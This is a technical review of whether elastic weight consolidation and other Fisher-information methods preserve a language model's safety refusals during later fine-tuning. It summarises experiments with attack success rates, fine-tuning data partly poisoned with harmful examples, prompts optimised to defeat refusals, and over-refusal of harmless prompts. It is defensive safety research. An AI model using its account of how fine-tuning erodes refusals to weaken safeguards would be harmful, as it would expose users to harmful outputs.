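Take the earlier model with a single weight, the log-odds of refusing. If the model refuses with probability $p$, its true Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. With a written refusal as the only answer, the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$:

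| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | True ÷ empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 999 |

The empirical Fisher falls so quickly as the model grows more confident that a confident refusal looks almost unimportant. The true Fisher also falls, but much more slowly.

Because the error depends on confidence, it changes how much each prompt contributes relative to the others. Suppose a developer uses 100 harmful prompts that all depend on this weight, and the model refuses 99 of them with 99% probability and the last with 50%. The last prompt contributes 20% of the total true Fisher but 96% of the empirical one. If different weights controlled different refusals, the empirical penalty would mostly protect the weights behind the refusal the model had learned least well.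 The developer could increase $\lambda$ until the confident refusals had enough protection, but the penalty on the uncertain one would then be about a hundred times stronger than intended.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that the empirical Fisher is not a sampled estimate of the true Fisher, because it uses answers from the data rather than answers sampled from the model. The two converge if the model can match the real distribution of answers and has seen enough data for its size. Kunstner and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely in deep learning, since large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. When they do, the gradients on the training answers approach zero, and so does the empirical Fisher.

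High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good empirical Fisher either. In one of their examples, simple classifiers with at least 85% accuracy had badly wrong empirical Fishers, while a classifier with 73% accuracy, which made the right assumptions about its data, had a good one. Most of their other tests concern optimisers, which divide each step by the Fisher, so a value that is too small makes the step too large. In a penalty, the same error removes protection. Martens also considers the empirical Fisher much less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature.

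Kunstner and colleagues recommend sampling one answer from the model for each input, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same compute as the empirical one. But a language model generates answers token by token, so sampling whole answers takes more compute than processing written ones. It takes less compute to keep the written text as context and sample only the token to score at each position.

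Sampling is also unreliable when the model is very confident in refusing. If it refuses with 99% probability, the squared gradient is 0.0001 when it refuses and 0.98 when it complies, so nearly all of the average comes from the rare cases where it complies. There is a 37% chance that 100 samples include no such cases, and the estimate is then no better than the empirical Fisher. Estimating this one entry to within about 10% takes nearly 10,000 samples. For a single token, a developer can avoid the problem by calculating the average over all possible tokens, but for LLaMA2-7B that means 32,000 tokens.

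Some recent language-model methods do use sampled answers. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) computes a diagonal Fisher once before fine-tuning, using answers sampled from the reference model to avoid the bias that Kunstner and colleagues described. However, its prompts come from the new task. If those prompts were maths problems, the Fisher would measure how much each weight affects the model's maths answers, and it could miss weights that matter only for refusals.

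### Adding up the tokens of an answer

A refusal is a sequence of tokens, and this creates another difference between fixed and sampled answers. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum $g_1+g_2+\dots+g_T$. Squaring that sum produces a term for each token and cross terms between every pair of tokens:

$$\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)^\top=\sum_t g_t\,g_t^\top+\sum_{s\ne t}g_s\,g_t^\top$$

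If the model samples its own text, the cross terms average to zero. Given the earlier tokens, the next token's gradient averages to zero over the model's distribution, for the same reason that the first-order term vanished in the KL derivation. An earlier token's gradient is already fixed at that point, so multiplying by it still gives an average of zero. The cross terms remain when the text is a written answer, because its tokens are not sampled from the model and there is no such average to take.

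Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens, the model gives each a probability of 99%, and all of them depend on the same log-odds weight. The true Fisher value for that weight is $20\times0.0099=0.198$. Squaring each token's gradient in the written answer and adding the squares gives $20\times0.0001=0.002$, while squaring the gradient of the whole written answer gives $(20\times0.01)^2=0.04$. Many training programs average the loss over tokens instead of adding it up, which would reduce that last figure to 0.0001. Two developers could therefore report empirical Fisher values for the same refusals that differ by a factor of 400. When refusals vary in length, the choice of calculation also changes how much long ones count relative to short ones.

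### Five ways to compute a diagonal

EWC's original paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher, and later programs do it differently. To see how much this matters, van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions of the diagonal. The exact version calculates

$$F_{ii}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_y p(y\mid x_n)\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

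where the inner sum covers every possible class for each of the $N$ examples. One alternative does the same calculation on only 500 examples. Another samples one class from the model, and the empirical version uses the correct class. The last version adds up the gradients of 128 examples and then squares the total.

In the main test, a small image network learned to tell apart two kinds of picture from the CIFAR-10 collection, then two more, until it had learned five pairs:

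| Diagonal Fisher | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One sampled class per example | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Empirical, squared after batching | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

*Averages over 30 runs in van de Ven's experiments, at the best penalty strength for each method.*

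All five versions prevented most of the forgetting. The exact version did best, but its 1.6-point lead over the empirical one is not decisive because each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. On an easier test with handwritten digits, the five versions scored between 98.93% and 99.12%, against 85.41% without a penalty.

The best penalty strength, $\lambda$, differed far more between versions than the accuracy did. On the digits, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. A researcher who copied $\lambda$ from a paper that computed the Fisher differently could get almost no penalty, or one so strong that the network stopped learning. They might then wrongly conclude that EWC doesn't work. When computing time is limited, van de Ven recommends using the exact calculation on fewer examples.

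Zheng and colleagues found the same ranking on ViT-B/16, a larger image model with about 86 million weights, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. Final accuracy was 88.32% with the exact Fisher, 88.28% with the exact Fisher on 500 examples, 88.10% with sampled classes and 87.91% with the empirical Fisher. These gaps are small enough to be chance. The best $\lambda$ was 10⁵ for both exact versions and 10⁷ for the other two. The hundredfold difference between exact and sampled is odd because both estimate the same quantity, so the best $\lambda$ should be about the same. The program may have scaled the Fisher values differently, or accuracy may have been similar over a wide range of $\lambda$.

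### Squaring after batching

Squaring the gradient of a whole batch is popular because PyTorch, a widely used programming library, ordinarily returns the total gradient for a batch, not the gradient for each example. Avalanche and PyCIL, two libraries for continual learning, square that total, and van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in the field.

If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, their average squared gradient is 1. Their total is 0, so the batched version treats the weight as unimportant, although both answers depend on it. More generally, suppose the gradients in a batch of $b$ examples have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of the squares is $\sigma^2+m^2$, while the expected square of the batch's average gradient is

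$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+m^2$$

If the mean gradient is zero, batching only divides every entry by $b$, and a larger $\lambda$ corrects this. If the program sums the gradients instead of averaging them, the entries are too large, and $\lambda$ has to be smaller. Being able to correct the scale this way may be why the batched version did about as well as the ordinary empirical Fisher in van de Ven's tests. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) offers similar evidence. It reuses the running record of squared batch gradients that some optimisers already keep. After rescaling by dataset size, this record worked much better in EWC than giving every weight the same importance.

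The gradients of written refusals are less likely to average to zero. If the model refuses with 99% probability, every refusal example pushes the log-odds weight slightly upwards, and the same may be true of weights that control a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Batching keeps these shared pushes at full strength but shrinks the variation between examples by a factor of $b$. The penalty could then protect the weights that control common refusal wording better than those that distinguish one harmful request from another.

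### Importance weights that vanish

Two papers from 2026 describe EWC penalties that became too weak because the model had learned the old task too well. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, the penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss when the researchers computed the Fisher after training had converged, so they computed it at the tenth pass through the data, when the gradients were still large. Their Fisher values were bound to shrink as the predictions improved, because they squared gradients on the correct answers. For a model that predicts numbers and trains on squared error, the true Fisher doesn't depend on the size of the errors and would not have vanished. A larger $\lambda$ might also have fixed this.

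Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace the same problem to the final layer of a classifier. The gradient for each class's score is $p_k-y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the model is confident and right, these differences are close to zero, and so are the importance weights. Liu and Chang attribute the problem to the Fisher matrix itself, but their formula uses the correct answers, so it is the empirical Fisher.

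Their remedy is to reverse the sign of every score while computing importance. A model that gives the correct answer a high probability then appears to give it a low one, and the gradient becomes large. In a test where a network learned to classify photographs into 50 classes and then learned ten more groups of five classes, this raised final accuracy from 5.76% to 58.94%. They also took a model that answers questions about images and trained it on four tasks in turn. Reversing the signs raised its final accuracy on the second task from 52.13% to 66.51%, and it learned the last task as well as it did without the reversal.

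These are large improvements, but the reversed values no longer measure Fisher information. In the one-weight model, a 99% refusal gets an importance of 0.98 and a 50% refusal gets 0.25, whereas the true Fisher values are 0.0099 and 0.25. The reversal may help because it protects confident behaviour against large changes, whose effect the Fisher formula underestimates. For the earlier move from 99% refusal to 50%, a value of about 0.06, six times the true Fisher at the starting point, would have given the right divergence. The photograph experiments used PyCIL, which squares batch gradients, so part of the improvement might disappear in a comparison with an exact Fisher using its own best $\lambda$.

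Safety-trained models are likely to have this problem, since the training makes them very confident about refusing. The hundredfold drop in safety curvature that Guo and colleagues found after extra safety training is consistent with this. Measuring the Fisher before safety training has finished, as in the battery paper, would give larger values, but they would describe a model that refuses less reliably. A company that downloads the finished model can't do this.

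### Penalties under LoRA

Zheng and colleagues write LoRA's change to a weight matrix as $\Delta W=AB$, the product of two thin matrices. $A$ starts at zero and $B$ starts with random values, so their product starts at zero. (Many programs swap the names.) A developer can apply the Fisher penalty to $A$ and $B$ separately or to their product.

At the start, the separate penalty lets $B$ move freely, however important the underlying weights are. The gradient for $B$ is multiplied by $A$, which is zero, so every Fisher entry for $B$ is also zero.

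Suppose the change to a single weight is $ab$, with $a=0$ and $b=1$ at the start, and the weight itself has a Fisher entry of 9. The entry for $a$ is $9b^2=9$, and the entry for $b$ is $9a^2=0$. Three possible outcomes of training show the effect:

| $a$ | $b$ | Change to the weight | Penalty on the factors | Penalty on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
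| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.045 |

The first two outcomes change the model identically, but the separate penalty for the second is a hundred times smaller. In practice $b$ may not move that far, and the separate penalty is accurate as long as $b$ stays near its starting value. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises the factors for moving away from their starting values and offers K-FAC as an alternative to the diagonal. K-FAC can capture interactions within a factor, but it can't recover information about $B$ from gradients that were all zero.

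Zheng and colleagues prove that penalizing changes to $A$ and $B$ separately generally differs from penalizing changes to their product, because separate penalties leave out the interaction between the two matrices. They then compared the methods on ViT-B/16, which learned 100 kinds of image in ten successive groups. Final accuracy was 82.99% with no penalty, 86.41% with separate penalties and 87.91% with a penalty on the product. Most of the product penalty's advantage over separate penalties came from learning new groups better, since both methods protected the old groups about equally well.

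A fourth version, which measured the Fisher on the original pretrained model and kept it fixed, reached only 83.87%. The Fisher was probably of little use because Zheng and colleagues measured it before the model had learned the tasks it was meant to protect. They attribute the poor result to noise from the frozen weights, but they also prove that the gradient for the full weight matrix is the same as the gradient for the LoRA change, so the frozen weights can't be adding anything. A developer protecting refusals would measure the Fisher after safety training, so this result is not a reason to avoid doing so.

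Penalising the product gives up part of LoRA's memory saving, because it needs a Fisher entry for every weight that LoRA can change. In the ViT-B/16 experiment, it added 6 gigabytes, compared with 4 for separate penalties. For LLaMA2-7B, the memory needed depends on where the developer applies LoRA. Applying it to two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers requires a diagonal Fisher with 1.07 billion entries, which takes up 4.3 gigabytes. LoRA still avoids the need to store a separate copy of the old model, because the frozen weights already provide one.

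### Evidence from larger models

The comparisons between exact, sampled and empirical Fishers all use image models with at most about 86 million weights. Zheng and colleagues also tested their product penalty on language models, the largest with about a billion weights. The penalty did slightly better on average than other LoRA methods at learning a series of text-classification tasks. They used the empirical Fisher in all of these tests, so the results don't show how much the approximation reduced accuracy.

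The best evidence for models with 7 to 8 billion weights comes from editing facts. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 successive changes to what a model states as fact, using a diagonal empirical Fisher to limit the damage to everything else. They computed it from 1,000 general-knowledge questions, squaring each example's gradient separately. On Llama-3-8B, the score for leaving related facts alone was 75.68 with the Fisher values and 72.22 when every weight had the same importance, while the edits succeeded equally often. Replacing the Fisher values with random numbers made the results worse on all three measures.

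Even this crude version of the Fisher therefore carries some useful information in a large language model. The largest 1% of its values seem especially important, since replacing them with the layer's median lowered the score to 74.03. However, the score also varied between 73.48 and 75.13 depending on how many questions the researchers used to compute the Fisher, so some of these differences may be noise. They also kept the same $\lambda$ when they replaced the Fisher values, which may have changed the overall strength of the penalty. General-knowledge answers are probably less uniformly confident than trained refusals, so the empirical Fisher's error may be larger for refusals than it was in this experiment.

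Researchers could measure the error for refusals in a 7-billion-weight model without ever storing the full matrix. For a particular fine-tuning update $\Delta\theta$, the full Fisher cost is

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top\Delta\theta)^2\big]$$

so a program needs only one gradient at a time and its dot product with the update. Comparing the result with the diagonal and K-FAC estimates would show how much each approximation loses on a real update. Comparing it with the KL divergence between the two models would show how much of the error comes from the Fisher formula itself.

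## Does elastic weight consolidation preserve safety in experiments?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced the loss of refusals in most direct tests on safety-trained language models, but other methods usually reduced it further. In some of the tests, EWC also stopped the model from learning much of its new task. At least five papers include a direct test. In four of them, the researchers compared EWC with their own method, so they had little reason to tune EWC carefully.

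### Six methods on three tasks

The fifth paper, by Alssum and colleagues, does not promote a method of its own. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with EWC and five other methods from continual learning. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on the 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three tasks: solving maths problems, labelling 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or completing 10,000 Python programming tasks.

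Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in what the model computes instead of changes in its weights. It runs the new model and a frozen copy of the reference model on each maths problem and compares their last hidden states, the numbers from which each calculates its next-token scores:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a maths problem and $h$ the hidden state, so LwF uses no safety examples during fine-tuning.

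Three of the methods keep a small store of safety examples, 250 for maths and sentiment and 500 for code. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores each harmful request $x$ with the reference model's raw token scores $z$, and penalises the new model for giving different scores $f_\theta(x)$:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

Average Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) uses the stored examples to compute a safety gradient. If a maths step would raise the loss on those examples, A-GEM first removes the part of the maths gradient that conflicts with safety:

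$$g_{\text{task}}\leftarrow g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

Refresh Learning mixes the stored examples into training. Before each step, it also briefly moves the weights in the direction that makes the new task worse, mostly changing weights with small safety Fisher values, to prevent over-memorising. MagMax is applied after training. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change from the base model after maths training, and keeps the larger one.

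| Method | Maths ASR | Maths score | Sentiment ASR | Sentiment score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
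| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

*Alssum and colleagues' results with harmless data. ASR is the attack success rate, averaged over AdvBench, DirectHarm and HexPhi; lower is safer.*

When the model was fine-tuned on maths, EWC reduced the attack success rate by about a third, while every other method brought it down to 16% or less. On code, EWC removed most of the attack success rate, but the model solved only 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning. On sentiment, ordinary fine-tuning did hardly any damage to safety, so there was little for EWC to prevent.

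The maths scores come from 500 problems, so each has a standard error of nearly two points, and EWC's score is indistinguishable from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary run used batches of only five examples, and small batches weakened safety in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A better-tuned run might have started well below 66%.

Refresh Learning, which uses Fisher information, reached a very low attack success rate, but it also replays safety examples. DER and A-GEM did about as well by using stored examples without Fisher information, so there is no sign that Fisher information helped.

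### Poisoned data and over-refusal

Alssum and colleagues next made 10% to 30% of the fine-tuning data harmful. They kept the three methods that had best balanced safety and task performance, and dropped EWC, Refresh Learning and MagMax. They also added a method from *Lisa* (2024) that alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, and penalizes moving far from the weights at the last switch.

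| Method | No harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% | Harmless prompts refused, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| Alternating training | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |

*ASR after maths training with different shares of harmful data, and over-refusal, in Alssum and colleagues' experiments.*

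LwF failed once a fifth of the data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues suggest that matching another model becomes difficult on data very unlike its training data. The compliant answers may also eventually outweigh a penalty of fixed strength.

I would be careful with LwF's good result at 10%.

 

In the main results, EWC's attack success rate (ASR) is identical with and without harmful data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). This could be a copying error, because every other method's ASR rose when harmful data was added. A-GEM's, for example, rose from 0.9% to 16.6% on maths at the same level of poisoning.

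Models trained with DER or alternating training refused many more harmless prompts than models trained with LwF. The comparison leaves out the reference model, so it's unclear whether these two methods made the model more cautious or kept it as cautious as it already was.

DER needs few safety examples. With 50 stored examples instead of 250, its ASR at 10% poisoning rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A developer who has enough safety prompts to estimate a Fisher matrix therefore has enough for DER. EWC would still be useful to a company that receives the Fisher values from the original developer but not the prompts.

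### Would a different penalty strength have helped?

EWC's penalty looks too weak on maths, since the model learned maths about as well as it did without the penalty and still lost many of its refusals. A larger $\lambda$ might have helped. On code the penalty looks too strong, but a smaller $\lambda$ would presumably have raised the ASR along with the code score. A-GEM had a lower ASR than EWC and more than twice its code score, so changing $\lambda$ alone would probably not have closed that gap.

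Alssum and colleagues list their learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings, but not the value of $\lambda$ or how they chose it. They also don't say how they estimated the Fisher matrix or whether they penalised LoRA's two factors or their product. They kept the training settings fixed across tasks, and if those included $\lambda$, one value had to suit maths, sentiment and code.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, tested how much the value matters. Vaccine is a form of safety training that disturbs the model's internal states while it learns to refuse, so that later disturbances do less damage. They applied it to Llama2-7B, then fine-tuned with EWC on data that were one-tenth harmful:

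| Penalty | Sentiment ASR | Sentiment score | News ASR | News score | Maths ASR | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.8% | 17.6% | 43.8% | 28.8% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| None | 48.2% | 93.8% | 47.8% | 89.2% | 69.4% | 20.2% |
| $\lambda=10^6$ | 48.8% | 93.6% | 48.0% | 89.0% | 69.8% | 21.2% |
| $\lambda=10^9$ | 44.6% | 92.2% | 44.8% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 19.4% |
| $\lambda=10^{12}$ | 43.0% | 54.4% | 43.2% | 58.6% | 42.8% | 6.2% |

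*Huang and colleagues' results. The news task is to sort articles into four topics.*

With $\lambda = 10^9$, EWC prevented most of the rise in ASR on sentiment and news and lowered task scores by less than two points. The ASR differences are only three or four points on 500 prompts, so chance could explain much of them, but the effect appeared on both tasks. On maths, the same $\lambda$ had no effect, and $10^{12}$ stopped almost all learning. A useful value may lie in the thousandfold gap between them. The maths runs were also about twelve times as long as the sentiment runs, which gave the weights more time to move.

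Such large values of $\lambda$ suggest that the Fisher entries were very small. The loss on the safety data was about 0.004 when fine-tuning began. If that loss is an average over tokens, it corresponds to a probability of about 99.6% per token. In the one-weight model, the empirical Fisher would then be about 250 times smaller than the true Fisher, and a larger $\lambda$ only partly corrects this error.

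### Comparison with an unweighted penalty

Huang and colleagues also tested EWC after ordinary safety training. On the sentiment task, EWC gave the same ASR, 50.6%, in nine runs with different amounts of data and different shares of harmful examples, while the ASR of ordinary fine-tuning ranged from about 49% to 61%. The penalty may have frozen the model's answers to harmful requests, or the repeated figure may be a mistake. If the answers were frozen, the reference model was already giving unsafe answers about half the time, and EWC preserved that behaviour. On maths, EWC reduced the ASR from 68.4% to 51.4%, but it also reduced the maths score from 23.4% to 5.8%.

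*Lisa*, from the same research group, gives a very different result for nearly the same sentiment experiment. With 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, EWC's accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 86.8% in *Vaccine*. Both papers used Llama2-7B with the same LoRA rank, learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and ordinary fine-tuning reached about 95% in both. The difference must come from the safety training or from how the researchers implemented EWC. (Accuracy can fall below 50% on a two-way choice because a model that hasn't learned the task often answers in full sentences instead of one word.)

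One of *Lisa*'s other experiments provides the comparison that most tests of EWC lack. When the researchers removed the safety steps from alternating training, what remained was ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty that treats every weight alike. With 5,000 sentiment examples, a tenth of them harmful, the results were:

| Training | ASR | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 33.8% | 3.6% |
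| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| EWC | 41.8% | 11.6% |
| Unweighted penalty | 32.0% | 86.0% |

*Results from Lisa; lower ASR is safer.*

The unweighted penalty did better than EWC on both measures. This result comes from one task, and the two penalties weren't matched in strength, so it doesn't show that Fisher weights are harmful in general. The unweighted penalty also left the model almost unable to do the maths task, with a score of 4.2%.

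EWC's result is still odd, because a penalty strong enough to prevent learning should also preserve refusals. The penalty may have held the weights with large Fisher entries almost still and left the others nearly free. Changing those other weights might not have been enough to learn the task, but it could still have damaged refusals. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found evidence of the same weakness in their noise test on the Atari network.

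### The role of LoRA and missing safety data

Part of the problem may be how EWC works with LoRA. In their EWC tests, Huang and colleagues used the same LoRA factors for safety training and the later task, and penalised changes from the factors' values after safety training. Neither factor is zero when the later task begins, so both can have useful Fisher values. But a penalty on the factors leaves out the interaction between them. Zheng and colleagues' penalty on the product of the factors also works with a single shared set, but they published it in 2026, after *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and the tests by Alssum and colleagues.

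After fine-tuning on harmless maths data, ASR was 44.8% with EWC and 2.7% with LwF, even though LwF never processed a harmful request in that experiment. A lack of safety examples during fine-tuning therefore can't by itself explain EWC's worse result. Perhaps maths training changes how the model begins all its answers, and LwF resists that change because it also appears in answers to maths problems. LwF also measures the combined effect of all the weight changes as training proceeds, whereas EWC adds up a separate penalty for each weight.

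LwF scored somewhat lower on maths than EWC, 20.4% against 23.8%, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty. LwF reduced the maths score more on Mistral-7B, to 36.6% against 49.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. A fair comparison would require increasing EWC's $\lambda$ until both methods gave the same maths score, but Alssum and colleagues don't report one.

### Several tasks in a row

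In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested EWC on newer models. They fine-tuned each model in turn on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, and averaged its ASR on AdvBench over the four stages. Their own method trains only on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. They also tried training on a random 20%, penalising KL divergence from the safety-trained model, and O-LoRA, which makes each new task use directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks.

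| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selected fifth of the data | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

*Average ASR over four stages and three runs in Bach and colleagues' experiments; lower is safer.*

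EWC halved the ASR on Qwen2.5 without lowering the average task score, its best result in the five papers. On the other two models, training on a random fifth of the data protected refusals better than EWC. Bach and colleagues write that EWC worsened safety on Llama, but their own AdvBench figures show a small improvement. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, Llama's ASR was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Both Llama differences are small compared with the variation between runs and stages.

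The researchers describe EWC as a way to protect weights that matter for tasks, and they wanted to avoid needing safety data. They may therefore have computed the Fisher values on data from the earlier tasks, without any examples of refusals. If so, EWC protected refusals only as a side effect, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well EWC works when the Fisher matrix is measured on harmful requests.

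In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and then code. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. It fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA and to 52.1 with EWC, but EWC also reduced the average task score from 62.7 to 59.4. Adding 10% safety examples to each dataset gave higher scores than EWC for both safety (64.8) and the tasks (60.9). The pattern was the same on Mistral-7B. When harmful requests included text optimised to defeat refusals, the Llama model refused 36.4% of them with EWC and 31.2% without it.

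The starting average of 91.4 seems too high. Even a model with perfect refusals and no measured bias would need a truthfulness score of at least 74% to reach it. The newer models in Bach and colleagues' experiments scored between 38% and 50% on the same truthfulness test after fine-tuning, though the scoring may differ. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

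Guo, Wu and Yiu recomputed the Fisher matrix for each new subject. If they also moved the anchor to the latest weights, the later penalties protected a model that had already lost some of its refusals. Moving the anchor is correct in Huszár's derivation, where each round of training ends at a good compromise between the tasks. It is less suitable when a round has damaged safety, because the next penalty then makes the damage harder to repair.

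None of the five papers tested Synaptic Intelligence or Memory Aware Synapses. Memory Aware Synapses would be easy to add to the experiments, since it needs only the finished model and some prompts. If its importance values were computed from the model's raw token scores, they would not shrink just because the model had become confident in refusing, so the method might avoid one of EWC's likely problems.

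## Do other uses of Fisher information work better?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses Fisher information to set a separate penalty for each weight. Newer methods use it to choose directions in weight space, with better reported results. The most successful, SafeAnchor, kept 93% of a model's safety score through three rounds of fine-tuning, while EWC kept 57%. But none of the main experiments shows that Fisher weighting caused the improvement, and only SafeAnchor clearly measures the Fisher information of safety behaviour.

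### Blocking directions instead of penalising them

Guo, Wu and Yiu designed SafeAnchor and compared it with EWC on medicine, law and code. SafeAnchor starts from 500 examples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The examples are harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. For each matrix that LoRA changes, SafeAnchor computes the empirical Fisher over the LoRA weights, including the interactions between them. It then keeps enough of the leading eigenvectors to account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, which takes about eight on average.

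If the columns of $V$ are those eigenvectors and $g$ is the gradient of the task loss, each training step uses

$$\tilde g=g-VV^\top g$$

which removes the part of the gradient that lies in the protected directions. An EWC penalty is zero at the start and has to compete with the task loss as the weights move. Projection works from the first step, and a larger task gradient can't overpower it. However, it does nothing about directions that aren't on the list.

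Full projection can make the task harder to learn, so SafeAnchor puts back a share $\alpha$ of what it removed:

$$\alpha=\max\left(0,\;1-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}F\right)$$

$\operatorname{tr}F$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the average squared length of the safety gradients. The method fully protects a matrix with a trace of 2 or more, but restores 95% of the blocked gradient when the trace is 0.1. Confident refusals have small gradients, so the projection weakens as the model gets better at refusing.

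SafeAnchor also has two parts that don't use Fisher information. One penalises the KL divergence, on the safety prompts, from the model as it stood before the current round. The other tests the model on 200 harmful prompts after each round and, if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, trains it briefly on a mixture of safety and task examples. Guo, Wu and Yiu added the parts one at a time:

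| Version | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Partial projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Partial projection and KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Complete SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

*Llama-2-7B-Chat after three rounds of fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. The safety score was 91.4 beforehand.*

Projection accounts for most of the improvement, even though it leaves nearly all of the space free for fine-tuning. LoRA's addition to one of these matrices has 131,072 weights, and projection blocks only eight directions. Blocking them still lowered task scores by 4.4 points, so ordinary fine-tuning must have relied on them heavily. That fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety and new tasks share directions. It also suggests that a model can learn most of a new task without using the shared directions.

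The results were similar in several variations of the experiment. On Mistral-7B, the final safety score was 82.6 with SafeAnchor and 39.2 with ordinary LoRA. Changing the order of the three subjects made little difference. After two further rounds, on finance and science, the Llama model scored 81.6 with SafeAnchor and 24.9 with ordinary LoRA. When harmful requests included text optimised to defeat refusals, the model trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of them, about twice the rate with EWC. Using 100 safety examples instead of 500 lowered the score only to 83.1.

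Partial projection preserved safety better than full projection, which is hard to explain because partial projection leaves some of the task gradient in the protected directions. Perhaps full projection pushes training into other directions that also affect refusals.

The projection is also less exact than the formula suggests. One of LoRA's two factors normally starts at zero, so the first set of eigenvectors covers only that factor and does not constrain the other. The experiments also use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately and can turn a projected step back towards the directions it was meant to avoid. SafeAnchor did well despite this, but I want to see the result replicated, especially as the starting score of 91.4 looks too high.

 

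Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence about Fisher weights. The leading eigenvectors of an empirical Fisher are the main directions of the gradients used to build it. SafeAnchor blocks these directions equally once it has chosen them, so their eigenvalues no longer matter. The experiment is better evidence for avoiding the directions of safety gradients than for weighting those directions by sensitivity.

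A useful control would instead block the eight leading directions computed from ordinary instructions. If refusals survived equally well, the protection would come from limiting fine-tuning in general, not from anything specific to safety. Blocking eight random directions would be too weak a control, because they would contain only about 0.006% of a typical gradient's squared length.

### Right angles in the Fisher metric

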